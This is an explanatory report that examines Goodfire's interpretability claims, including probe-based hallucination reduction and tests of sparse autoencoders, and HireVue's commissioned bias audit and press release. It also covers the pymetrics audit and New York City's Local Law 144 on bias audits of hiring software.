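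### Hallucinations cut by half

The funding announcement makes a more specific claim, that Goodfire "reduced hallucinations in an LLM by half using interpretability-informed training". An LLM is a large language model, and a hallucination is a falsehood that the model presents as fact. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind the claim. The researchers used Gemma 3 12B, a fairly small model that Google lets anyone download. They gave it questions that call for long factual answers, on law, biology, history and other subjects, and trained it as follows.

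1. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more powerful Google model, picked out the checkable claims in Gemma's answers and looked them up on the web.
2. The team trained probes to predict Gemini's verdicts. A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations for signs of one particular thing, in this case that a claim is false.
3. When the probes flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep it, withdraw it or correct it.
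4. Other probes scored the withdrawals and corrections, and the training adjusted Gemma to earn higher scores.

The method relies on Gemma's activations containing better information about its mistakes than Gemma can express in text. The experiments support this. When the team used the probes to choose among 256 possible responses to each false claim, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points higher than when Gemma graded its own responses. Scoring 300 steps of training with the probes cost about $3,800, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web searches.

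The complete system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model, so "by half" slightly understates the reduction. But only 10 of those 58 points came from the retrained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 13 came from the withdrawals and corrections, and 35 came from inserting them while Gemma was still writing, which reduced hallucinations in the rest of the answer. The last two effects require the probes to run whenever anyone uses the model.

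Training therefore accounts for less of the reduction in hallucinations than the announcement suggests. When the team attached the same monitor to the original Gemma, without this training, and inserted the monitor's corrections, hallucinations fell by roughly 31%. By that comparison, training added at most about 27 percentage points. A customer who ran the trained model without the monitor would get about a tenth fewer hallucinations.

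The monitor caught only 56% of the false claims. Of those, Gemma corrected 22%, properly withdrew 36% and mishandled the other 42%, so it replaced only about one in eight of all the false claims with a true one. The answers contained an average of 59 checkable claims, down from 64, but this drop is far too small to explain the overall result. Scores on standard tests hardly changed.

A more serious limitation is that Gemini produced the labels used to train the probes and also graded the final results, using the same prompts and tools. If Gemini consistently mistakes some kind of falsehood for fact, the probes will learn to miss it and the evaluation will not count the error. Prasad and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and checked many of the labels by hand. All seven work at Goodfire, and they report no replication by anyone outside the company.

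The paper discloses nearly all of this, and its abstract says the 58% applies when the model runs "in tandem with our probing harness". The announcement omitted that condition and turned a claim about one monitored model answering one kind of question into a claim about training "an LLM".

The same announcement says Goodfire found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by studying the inside of a model of biological data. The company Prima Mente built the model and worked with Goodfire on the discovery. The announcement cites no confirmation by an outside group. The important test is whether the biomarkers identify the disease in new patients. They could do so even if Goodfire had misunderstood why the model relied on them, and even a perfect description of the model would not rule out a pattern peculiar to the patients in its data.

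### How a sparse autoencoder produces labelled features

A probe detects only what it has been trained to detect. A general inventory of what a model represents requires another method, and for several years the most popular was the sparse autoencoder. Goodfire used sparse autoencoders on Meta's Llama 3 models in 2024, and in October 2025 described using them for the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personal information.

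Researchers developed the method because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. In one well-known image model, a single neuron responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, in which a network has more concepts than neurons and so spreads each concept over many neurons. If so, reading neurons one by one would not work, but a second network might separate the concepts.

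Suppose the language model's activations at some point form a list of *d* numbers, *x*. The autoencoder turns *x* into a much longer list, *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from it:

*f* = ReLU(*Ax* + *a*)

*x̂* = *Bf* + *b*

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. *A*, *B*, *a* and *b* are numbers that the autoencoder learns by minimising

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The left-hand term is the error in rebuilding *x*, and the right-hand term penalises the autoencoder for using many entries of *f* at once. Some versions instead set a fixed limit on how many entries it can use. After training, perhaps a few dozen of many thousands of entries are above zero for any given word. Each entry is a feature, and people hope each corresponds to one concept.

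That formula rewards an autoencoder for reconstructing activations using few active features, and it has no term for concepts. Features get their meanings afterwards. Typically, software collects the passages on which a feature is most active, and a language model writes a short description of what they have in common, which customers see as the feature's label.

Labels made this way can be badly wrong. For example, a feature might be active on 200 passages in a collection of 10,000. The software labels it "fraud" because the 20 passages that activate it most strongly are all about fraud. Only 40 of the other 180 are about fraud, and the whole collection contains 300 fraud passages. The label looks perfect to anyone who checks only the top examples, yet 70% of the passages that activate the feature are not about fraud, and the feature misses 80% of the fraud passages in the collection. An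 insurer that used it to monitor a chatbot for fraud would get many false alarms and miss most cases.

Testing a feature's label means using it to predict the feature's activity on passages that nobody used to write the label, including passages with weak activity or none. It also means changing the feature's activity and checking how the model's answers change. If the feature represents fraud, strengthening it should push the answers towards fraud, and suppressing it should have the opposite effect.

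*Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?* describes a good demonstration of intervention by the research lab Transluce. Llama 3.1 8B had wrongly answered that 9.11 is bigger than 9.9. Transluce's software, which labels neurons without an autoencoder, showed strong activity in neurons associated with dates, the attacks of 11 September and Bible verses. In a calendar or a Bible, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed the neurons for dates and verses, the model answered correctly. This is much better evidence than a plausible label, though a sceptic would want to know whether suppressing the same number of random neurons would also correct the answer.

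### Testing the features

Casper's main complaint about Anthropic's work in 2024 was that it lacked such comparisons. He had published ten predictions about its next paper on sparse autoencoders, and judged that three came true. The paper showed that features could be found and used to change a model's behaviour, but not that this worked better than existing methods. Researchers outside the company soon began making that comparison.

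In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested autoencoders that Google had released for two of its Gemma 2 models. They took 500 concepts from the autoencoders' own labels, which should have given the autoencoders an advantage. Each method had to detect each concept in text and steer the model into including it in answers. A language model graded the steered answers from 0 to 2 on whether they included the concept, followed the user's instruction and read fluently.

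One very simple rival method, difference in means, averages the activations for text with the concept, does the same for text without it, and subtracts one average from the other.

| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by its label | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen using examples | 0.92 | 0.16 |

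Prompting the model to include the concept scored 0.89 for steering, more than five times the score for the autoencoder features. Prompting isn't always a substitute, because users can sometimes get a model to ignore its instructions. But it costs almost nothing, so a vendor that charges for steering should be able to show where its product works better.

The detection scores show how much a bad label can reduce accuracy. Good features existed for many of the concepts, and the researchers could find them with a set of examples, but choosing by label led them to worse ones. A customer who picks features from a labelled list is using the method in the second row. A customer with enough examples to use the method in the third row could use difference in means instead and skip the autoencoder.

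In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested sparse autoencoders in conditions that might favour them. They collected 113 classification tasks and made them harder, for instance by providing few examples, mislabelling some, or changing the kind of text between training and testing. They then compared a toolkit of ordinary methods with one that also included classifiers built on autoencoder features. For each task, they used whichever method in a toolkit had done best on practice data. The autoencoders won on some tasks, but adding them to the toolkit did not consistently improve the results. Comparing whole toolkits was sensible because almost any method will win on a few of 113 tasks, and a vendor could build an impressive demonstration from those wins.

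To test whether the features reflect anything a language model has learned, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, trained autoencoders on models with random parameters, which had learned nothing. Standard automatic tests rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from real models. People online compared this with an experiment in which a brain scanner appeared to detect activity in a dead salmon. A defender of autoencoders in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* objected that researchers had used random models as a check since 2023, and that real models contain features which random ones lack. The objection is fair, but the usual score may still fail to pick out those features, in which case a vendor should not offer it as proof.

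Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead, fixing parts of it at random values and training the rest. These partly random autoencoders scored nearly the same as fully trained ones: 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for classification, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's behaviour. The team also tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features it knew. They accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 9% of the features. A vendor can therefore truthfully report that its autoencoder reproduces most of a model's activity even when the autoencoder has found few of the model's actual concepts.

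Clear labels are at best a weak sign that a tool is useful. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders on three language models and ranked them by how interpretable their features were and by how well they steered the models. The correlation between the rankings was about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means perfect agreement. When two autoencoders were compared, the more interpretable one was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers selected the features that had the most effect on the model's output, steering improved a good deal, and the relationship between interpretability and steering disappeared or reversed.

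Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering – If You Select the Right Features*, distinguish features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make the model produce it. The usual labels describe what a feature responds to, so someone who steers by label may well choose a feature that has little influence on the output. Discarding such features made steering two to three times as effective, and competitive with methods that learn from labelled examples. Some of the autoencoders' poor results in *AxBench* therefore reflect how people chose the features, which is a partial defence of autoencoders but not of selling features by their labels.

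### A research method and a product

A researcher can benefit from a method that performs worse than simpler ones. Difference in means works only for a concept someone has already thought of. An autoencoder may find one nobody was looking for, and if nine of its ten suggestions are wrong, the researcher can test all ten and keep the other one. The evidence against autoencoders is much weaker for this use, since most of the tests above used concepts chosen in advance.

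Customers usually want to detect or stop a known problem, such as a chatbot that leaks personal data, rather than conduct open-ended discovery. For that purpose, the right comparison is with a prompt or a simple probe, and autoencoders have mostly done badly against these. Customers who do want open-ended discovery need to know how many of an autoencoder's suggestions turn out to be correct, which neither a gallery of good examples nor an average interpretability score will show.

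Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has drawn a similar conclusion for its research. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) explained that the team would stop trying to fully reverse-engineer models and concentrate on tasks where it could measure success. He cited work by Anthropic on whether Claude can tell that it is being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than complex methods.

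The researchers tested autoencoders that Google had published or that they had trained themselves, not Ember or Silico, and Goodfire's autoencoders may have been better. A buyer in 2024 might reasonably have assumed that a feature labelled "fraud" tracked fraud, but these results gave buyers after 2025 good reason to ask vendors for the comparison.

### Moving to other techniques

Goodfire has an obvious answer to the criticism of sparse autoencoders, which is that it has largely moved on. The list of papers published by Goodfire bears this out. The titles from 2024 are about autoencoders. Those from 2026 are mostly about probes, the geometry of activations and ways of taking apart a model's parameters, and one from May asks "Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?" (SAE is the usual abbreviation for sparse autoencoder.)

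It would be unfair to hold results about autoencoders against the hallucination result, because Prasad and colleagues used probes instead. Simple methods that learn from labelled examples, as probes do, beat autoencoders in the independent tests, so the company's move to probes was consistent with the evidence.

It is less convincing as a defence of the general claims. Ember offered "direct, programmable access" to a model's thoughts in 2025, and Silico offers a view inside every prediction in 2026. The promise has stayed much the same while the techniques behind it have changed. Outsiders needed a year or more to test autoencoders properly. If a company then switches techniques, those results no longer apply to its product, and the new techniques have not passed any test. Goodfire may not have intended this, as it happens when a young science and a product line develop together. A buyer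 should therefore ask for evidence about the technique in the version on sale.

The newest and most dramatic change came in October 2026, when Cammarata, a researcher at the company, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable without an autoencoder. In his account, the neuron for cats and cars responds to a V shape that both contain. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the old image model had seemed interpretable, but he found that 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the design, with the same network size and training data. He extends this to "most neurons in models up to trillions of parameters", but describes the essay as a working hypothesis.

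According to an *MIT Technology Review* report cited by *Media Monitor* (2026), one researcher called the essay the most important AI paper of the year. Chris Potts of Stanford, a co-author of *AxBench*, considered it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that anyone understands less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. There is no agreed way to measure such a percentage, so Hilton's figure is best read as a strongly held opinion. Cammarata's "most neurons" has the same problem, because a person can understand what makes a neuron respond and still not know what the network does with a million of them together.

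A companion paper in November, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), gave more evidence. It tested whether written descriptions of neurons could predict when the neurons fire, and compared neurons with random directions in the network's activity. Critics of autoencoders had been asking for this kind of check. The authors all work at Goodfire, but they have published an atlas of neurons that outsiders can examine. If they are right, engineers in the Ember period could have studied neurons directly instead of using autoencoders, and the company deserves credit for publishing evidence against its own earlier approach.

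In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the outside commentator testingthewaters (2026) praised the work and summarised one of its main results, that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations made the model's predictions only 2.9% worse by the usual measure. The commentator noted that nobody outside the leading laboratories can tell whether the findings apply to models with secret designs, and that the field set out to explain and anticipate behaviour nobody expected. An average over ordinary text gives little evidence about such behaviour. The 2.9% could be spread across all situations or concentrated in the rare ones where a model does something dangerous, and a description that predicts a neuron's activity on ordinary text may fail in those rare situations. Goodfire's promise that Silico will diagnose failures before they occur in production covers those situations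 too. Goodfire could support this promise by recording its predictions before a customer releases a model, and later publishing how many came true and which failures it missed.

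## HireVue's commissioned audit and how the company described it

On 12 January 2021, HireVue, a Utah company that sells job-interview software, released an outside auditor's report on some of its software and a press release about the findings. Buyers who could not test the software could then compare the report with the company's account of it.

### Interviews scored by software

HireVue's customers send questions to candidates, who record their answers on a webcam. By 2021 the company had more than 700 customers and had hosted over 18 million video interviews. People watched most of the recordings. Kahn (2021) reports in *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* that only about 20% of customers used the software that scores candidates.

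HireVue sold two kinds of scored assessment: pre-built ones, which rated general qualities such as adaptability, and custom ones, which predicted an outcome the employer chose, such as a candidate's future sales or performance reviews. The software analysed what candidates said and, in some models, how their faces moved. According to EPIC's *In re HireVue*, the company stated that facial expressions accounted for 10% to 30% of a candidate's score.

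### EPIC's complaint

On 6 November 2019 the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a US privacy group, filed a complaint about HireVue with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive and unfair business practices. EPIC alleged that HireVue acted unfairly by scoring people with secret algorithms that they could neither examine nor meaningfully challenge. It also alleged that HireVue acted deceptively by denying that it used facial recognition. According to EPIC, the FTC's definition of facial recognition includes software that analyses a face to predict emotions or expressions, which HireVue openly sold.

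The deception charge is weaker than EPIC's web page on the case suggests. The page quotes HireVue as claiming that it "does not use facial recognition technology", but in the AI Incident Database's copy of the complaint, the sentence continues "or track facial features for identity recognition purposes". HireVue may only have meant that it did not use faces to identify people, which nobody had accused it of doing. Candidates could still have concluded that their faces did not affect their scores.

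HireVue maintained that it had done nothing illegal, and the FTC does not appear to have taken any public action. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, the AI fairness expert on HireVue's advisory board, resigned in 2019 over the company's reluctance to stop analysing video.

### What the auditor examined

HireVue hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by the mathematician Cathy O'Neil. Her book *Weapons of Math Destruction* had made her a prominent critic of algorithmic decision-making, so her approval was valuable to HireVue.

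ORCAA carried out the audit in April and May 2020. *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020), its eight-page report dated 15 December, covers only one use of HireVue's products, pre-built assessments for early-career candidates, including college students. The candidates answered questions on video and played psychometric games. The software scored them in eight areas and ranked them. The top candidates went on to an in-person interview, the employer rejected those at the bottom, and a person reviewed the rest.

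ORCAA began its audit with documents that HireVue supplied. It then spoke to HireVue staff, a HireVue customer, an AI fairness researcher, and organisations representing minority and neuro-atypical candidates, asking how the assessments could fail and what a failure would mean for them. ORCAA and HireVue ranked the concerns by urgency and drew up a list of remedies.

VentureBeat's *What algorithm auditing startups need to succeed* points out that the report contains no analysis of training data or code. HireVue's own scientists did the statistical work. Lindsey Zuloaga, the company's chief data scientist, said in HR Brew's *What does an “audit” for bias in automated hiring tech really mean?* that ORCAA requested several analyses and that her team "provided everything that was asked for".

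ORCAA's first finding was that the "assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues". It also reported that HireVue makes sure every assessment meets the main legal standard for fair hiring on race, ethnicity, gender and age. HireVue sensibly compares the pass rates of different groups before releasing an assessment, and holds the assessment back if a gap is both large and statistically significant. But ORCAA published no pass rates, and the only impact ratio in the report, 0.93, comes from an invented example.

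"As advertised" is also a poor standard for an audit, because it depends on what the client chose to advertise, and ORCAA did not list the claims it had in mind. ORCAA checked whether the software predicted the scores that trained reviewers or psychometric tests would have given, and concluded that it did, but did not check whether high scorers turned out to be good employees.

HireVue's software set aside about 5% of videos for a person to score because they contained too little speech. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened more often to some ethnic groups, mainly because minority candidates gave very short answers, such as "I don't know", more often. HireVue checked that its training data included enough short answers and then let the software score them, which closed the gap in how often each group's videos went to a person. The remedy is hard to judge because ORCAA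 did not report how those candidates then scored, which probably mattered more to them.

ORCAA acknowledged the limits of its work. It had not examined custom assessments, and it described the audit as "not a comprehensive audit of HireVue's use of algorithms". It relied on HireVue's account of which remedies were in place. HireVue was still studying whether accents affected scores, and tested for bias related to disability or religion only when customers had the data.

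### The press release and the report

HireVue (2021) announced the results under a heading that said ORCAA "Reviews HireVue's AI Algorithms".

| HireVue's press release | ORCAA's report |
|---|---|
| "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised with regard to fairness and bias issues" | The same words, but beginning "The assessments", in a report on pre-built assessments |
| ORCAA audited "a representative use case" | The case is "not necessarily common or representative of HireVue's business overall" |
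| HireVue "proactively removed the visual analysis component from all of its new assessments" | Existing models keep their facial features until their annual review |
| Nothing on custom assessments | "This audit did not cover custom assessments" |
| Nothing on whether anyone checked the remedies | ORCAA has "not independently validated their implementation" |

The square brackets change the quotation's meaning instead of only clarifying it. "The assessments" in ORCAA's sentence are the ones it audited, while "[HireVue] assessments" sounds like everything the company sells. *Industry leadership* (Zuloaga, 2021), a blog post published the same day, misquotes the sentence by putting "The HireVue assessments" inside the quotation marks without brackets.

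The next sentence of the press release mentions that the audit concerned early-career candidates. But it also calls the case representative, so a reader who noticed the narrow scope would conclude that it didn't matter. ORCAA had specifically declined to call the case representative. It had encouraged HireVue to pick a "challenging" case because more can be learned from hard cases, and HireVue could have argued that a product that passes a hard test will probably pass easier ones. But that argument would not extend to custom assessments, which are trained on an employer's own records. If managers have given some groups unfairly low performance reviews, the software may learn to underrate them too.

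HireVue's announcement about facial analysis misled even attentive readers. It accurately said that the company had removed the feature from "new" assessments. EPIC (2021), which had brought the complaint, reported that HireVue would "stop relying on 'facial analysis' to assess job candidates". Maurer (2021), in *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, told personnel managers that the company had removed it from its screening assessments. Neither statement was yet true of the older models.

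"Proactively" is also doubtful. HireVue made the change in early 2020, after EPIC's complaint, and Parker, its chief executive, told VentureBeat that the decision followed bad press as well as an internal assessment. In the press release, HireVue mentioned only the research, which had found that faces added little once the software could analyse language well. Zuloaga told Kahn that nonverbal data usually contributed about 0.25% of a model's predictive power, and 4% for jobs with a lot of customer contact. Those figures are not directly comparable with the 10% to 30% of the score that came from facial expressions, but together they suggest that facial expressions had affected candidates' scores much more than they improved the predictions.

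### The critics and HireVue's reply

Alex Engler, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, a US research institute, made the main case against HireVue in *The Reason Auditors Are Struggling To Hold AI Accountable* (2021). He argued that the company had used a partial quotation to suggest that the audit cleared all its assessments. Liz O'Sullivan, a co-founder of Arthur, a vendor in the FinRegLab study, said in The Markup's *Can Auditing Eliminate Bias from Algorithms?* that turning ORCAA's "very thoughtful analysis into marketing collateral" undermined the whole field.

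HireVue replied that the report was public and that the press release had stated the audit's scope. Zuloaga said the company had been open to a broader audit and that ORCAA had asked to focus on one case. She still described that case as representative, saying it had "substantial overlap" with the assessments most candidates took. Parker denied that HireVue had mischaracterised anything.

Some of this reply is sound. The press release named early-career hiring and linked to the report, and most companies never publish their audits. HireVue also can't be blamed for a narrow scope if the auditor proposed it. But naming the scope does not excuse calling it representative. The overlap Zuloaga mentioned might have justified the word, but HireVue published no figures to support it.

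The report was also less public than HireVue implied. In January 2021, readers had to accept a legal agreement before they could see it. Engler had to promise not to share the document in any way, so he felt unable to quote the passages that supported his argument, although journalists could freely quote HireVue's version of the findings. By 2022, HR Brew was telling readers they could download the report from HireVue's website.

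The critics overstated some points as well. In his later Brookings analysis, *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, Engler claims the audit notes that it was not representative, when ORCAA had written "not necessarily". Kahn, who edits *Fortune*'s AI coverage, thought that HireVue seemed sincere and that other companies should follow its example. He reasonably pointed out that the alternative to such software is human interviewers, who are often bad at predicting who will do well. The audit also led to some improvements, including clearer instructions for candidates.

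ORCAA bears some responsibility for the confusion. It left the audit's scope out of its most quotable sentence and put the limits in other paragraphs. Including the phrase "the pre-built early-career assessments we reviewed" would have made that sentence much harder to misuse. When the results came out, ORCAA's website sent readers to HireVue for the report. O'Neil was best placed to correct HireVue's account but did not do so in public. She declined to comment to Engler and told The Markup that she could not discuss the audit. Jacob Appel, ORCAA's chief strategist, told VentureBeat that the lack of legal standards for audits had contributed to such problems.

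### The pymetrics audit

In the summer of 2020, researchers at Northeastern University audited pymetrics, another company that screened job applicants. The company had an employer's best workers play twelve games, then used its software to look for applicants who played similarly. It claimed that every model it released satisfied the four-fifths rule for sex and race.

pymetrics paid for this audit, just as HireVue had paid for ORCAA's, but on stricter terms. As Wilson, in *Algorithm Audits*, explains, the money went to the university as a research grant, and the lead auditor signed an agreement not to work for a competitor. He has published the contract and the budget. All the money arrived before pymetrics saw the findings. The researchers could publish unfavourable results after giving the company 30 days to fix any problems, and did not tell it in advance which tests they would run.

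They also had much better access. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, describe examining source code from seven completed client projects, and the full data from one of them. They looked into five questions:

1. Did the code calculate impact ratios correctly? It did.
2. Did the models use applicants' sex or race to make predictions? They did not.
3. Could a dishonest employer get a biased model past the checks? The researchers fed the system manipulated data, imagining for example an employer who has one person play the games 50 times and submits the results as 50 employees. Every model still had to pass the bias test before release.
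4. Could pymetrics' own staff release a biased model? Nothing in the software prevented it, but a data scientist had to complete a checklist of more than 100 questions, and a colleague had to review it.
5. Did the way pymetrics filled in missing data hide any bias? Some groups had more missing data than others, but the method made no real difference to the impact ratios.

For the fifth question, the researchers varied the pass mark on only one model. The model still satisfied the four-fifths rule when only the top 20% of applicants passed, a stricter cutoff than the top 30% and top 50% that pymetrics used in its own tests. This check was more demanding than Warden's for Endorsed, which used only the median.

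Wilson and colleagues concluded that pymetrics had passed, subject to a long list of exclusions. They had agreed beforehand not to question the company's choice of the four-fifths rule and not to test combinations of race and sex, such as Black men. They read the code for one heavily customised project, but their conclusion covers only the standard process. They did not examine the checks that pymetrics runs on models already in use. They relied on the company to select most of the projects at random and to supply genuine code, though they also watched its staff build and release a model.

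The most important question the audit left out was whether the games identify good workers. Wilson, a computer scientist, told HR Brew that he did not feel qualified to judge that. Without evidence that the games do, passing the four-fifths rule doesn't mean much to an employer, since choosing applicants by lottery would normally satisfy it too.

Four of the published paper's eight authors are pymetrics employees, which makes the audit look less independent. The paper states that these employees did not alter the methods or results. The university team (Wilson, Mislove and colleagues) also released a report it wrote alone, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, with one section on the company's trade secrets removed. Readers can compare it with the paper.

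Ryan Carrier, who runs ForHumanity, which develops rules for AI audits, dismissed both companies' audits as "a consulting gig" because no outside body had set the standards. Both audits did lack agreed standards, but they differed greatly. The Northeastern team tried to make the product fail and could have published the result if it had failed, while ORCAA mostly asked people what might go wrong and relied on HireVue for the answers.

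### Complaints since 2021

HireVue also commissioned Landers Workforce Science to audit the validity of its assessments. The firm again reviewed documents, interviewed people and tried the product. In January 2023 HireVue began audits under New York City's bias-audit law. No court or regulator has decided whether HireVue's scores are biased, although people have brought two sets of complaints.

In the first case, job applicants sued HireVue in January 2022 under an Illinois privacy law that requires companies to get consent before collecting biometric data, such as measurements of a face. A federal court allowed most of the claims to proceed in February 2024, according to Epstein Becker Green's *Deyerler v. HireVue Expands Biometric Privacy Law to AI Video Interview Platform*. In late 2025 the judge refused another request to dismiss the case. Two months later, Bloomberg Law's *Job Seekers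 Drop HireVue Lawsuit Over Biometric Data Collection* (2026) reported that the three plaintiffs had dropped it in a joint filing with the company. The court never decided whether HireVue had broken the law, and the case was about consent rather than the accuracy or fairness of the scores.

The second complaint is closer to what ORCAA examined. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and other groups complained to Colorado's civil rights agency and the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission about HireVue and Intuit, which makes tax software. They acted for D.K., a Deaf Pawnee woman who had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons. ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) alleges that she earned a bonus every year and that her manager encouraged her to apply for promotion. Intuit required a HireVue interview. Parts of the audio had no subtitles, so D.K. asked for captions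 typed by a person, which Intuit allegedly did not provide. She did not get the job and received feedback to "practice active listening".

The ACLU argues that HireVue's speech recognition was likely to transcribe D.K.'s speech incorrectly because of her accent and lower her score. It cites a study in which several speech-recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. The study makes the allegation plausible but does not prove it. Investigators would have to establish whether software scored D.K.'s interview, how accurately it transcribed her, and whether the score affected Intuit's decision. Neither agency has announced a finding.

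Even if true, the allegation would not contradict ORCAA, which had listed accents as unfinished work and disability as something HireVue could test only sometimes. An employer would have known to ask about both from reading the report, but not from reading the press release alone.

In June 2026 Hirevue launched an AI Interviewer that talks to candidates and advertised it as "Grounded in Validated Hiring Science" (Hirevue, 2026). The claim is untested, and the science could be validated even if the product is not. A buyer should ask whether the validation covered this interviewer, and how well the product handles the speech of candidates with strong accents or speech disabilities.

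## New York City's bias-audit law

No law set out what an audit of hiring software had to cover, so HireVue and pymetrics each agreed on the terms of an audit with the auditor. The New York City Council then adopted the world's first such law, Local Law 144, in November 2021. It requires employers that use certain hiring software to get a bias audit every year and publish the figures. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, drafted the rules twice and postponed the start date twice, so employers did not have to comply until July 2023.

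### Which tools and employers it covers

The law applies to software that uses machine learning, statistics or AI to produce a score, category or recommendation about people seeking a job or promotion in the city. The software must also "substantially assist or replace" an employer's judgement. The city's final rule limits that phrase to three situations: the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached some other way. A résumé score that counts for 40% of a decision falls under the law if every other factor counts for less, but not if an interview counts for 60%. The law also doesn't cover software that looks for people who have not yet applied, because the rule defines a candidate as someone who has applied for a specific job.

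An employer that uses covered software has three duties.

1. **Audit.** An independent auditor must have tested the tool within the past year. The auditor needs no accreditation.
2. **Summary.** The employer must post the results on the jobs section of its website. They must include the source of the data, the number of applicants in each group, each group's rate and impact ratio, and the number of people whose sex or race is unknown.
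3. **Notice.** At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must tell applicants who live in the city about it, and name the qualifications and characteristics it will assess.

The notice must explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one. A notice on the employer's website is enough, so an applicant who applies through another site may never see it.

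The penalty is up to $500 for a first violation and between $500 and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of unlawful use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024) puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and says the law leaves unclear whether to count violations by system, applicant or job posting.

These duties apply to employers and employment agencies, not to the companies that make the software. A vendor that calls its product "compliant with Local Law 144" can therefore mean only that an auditor has tested the product in the way the rule describes. An employer that has never used a tool may rely on an audit of other employers' data, but once it has used the tool, it may rely on such an audit only if it also gave the auditor its own data. The bank in the first section could start using its hiring system by relying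 on the vendor's audit, but a year later it would have to contribute its own applicants' results or commission its own audit.

### No pass mark

Local Law 144 requires an employer to get an audit of the tool, post the figures and notify applicants. It does not set any result that the tool must achieve, so an employer that takes these steps has complied even if the figures are bad.

DCWP's rule includes an example in which a hypothetical employer uses software to score 168 applicants for "culture fit". Three-quarters of Hispanic men score above the median, but only a quarter of Asian women do, so the impact ratio for Asian women is 0.33. White applicants as a whole have a ratio of 0.58. DCWP presents this as a properly conducted audit and does not comment on the ratios. The groups are small, with only 12 Asian women, so chance could explain much of the gap, but an employer with 12,000 Asian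 women applicants and the same ratio would also comply.

Such an employer could still be breaking federal, state or city laws against discrimination. A different city body, the Commission on Human Rights, enforces the city laws. A statement that a tool has had its Local Law 144 audit means only that the tool has been measured for bias.

Early news coverage obscured this. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) quotes 2023 reports that companies would have to prove their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist" or "is free from racial and gender bias". A vendor could give customers the same impression just by mentioning the law.

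### The impact ratio and missing data

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software advances 50 of the men and 40 of the women. The men's selection rate is 50% and the women's is 40%. The men's impact ratio is therefore 1 and the women's is 0.40 ÷ 0.50 = 0.8.

The four-fifths rule comes from federal guidelines of 1978, under which agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio for women in this example is exactly 0.8. The rule calls for caution partly because a ratio does not reflect the size of the groups. With 100 men and 100 women, a gap this large would arise by chance about one time in six even if the software treated both sexes alike. The city does not require auditors to test whether a gap could be due to chance.

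Now add 50 applicants who did not state their sex. Under the city's rule, the auditor leaves them out of the calculation and reports how many there were, so the published ratio is still 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how different the ratio could be if everyone's sex were known. Take a group with *n* known applicants, of whom *s* advanced, and let *x* be the number of applicants whose group is unknown. Then

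*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ the group's selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*).

The women's rate would be lowest if all the unknown applicants were women and none advanced, and highest if they were all women and all advanced. Dividing these two rates by the men's rate, which stays at 50%, gives the range for the women's ratio.

| The 50 applicants of unknown sex | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
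|---|---|---|
| Left out, as in a published audit | 40/100 = 40% | 0.80 |
| All women, none advanced | 40/150 = 27% | 0.53 |
| All women, all advanced | 90/150 = 60% | 1.20 |
| Half women, none of those women advanced | 40/125 = 32% | 0.64 |
| Half women, all of those women advanced | 65/125 = 52% | 1.04 |

The published figure of 0.8 is therefore compatible with anything from 0.53, a serious disparity, to 1.2, which would mean that women advanced more often than men. The bottom two rows use a milder assumption, that women make up the same share of the unknown applicants as of the known ones. Gerchick and colleagues' method slightly understates the full range, because some of the unknown applicants could be men, which would change the men's rate too. If both rates can vary, the women's ratio could be anywhere between about 0.52 and 1.30.

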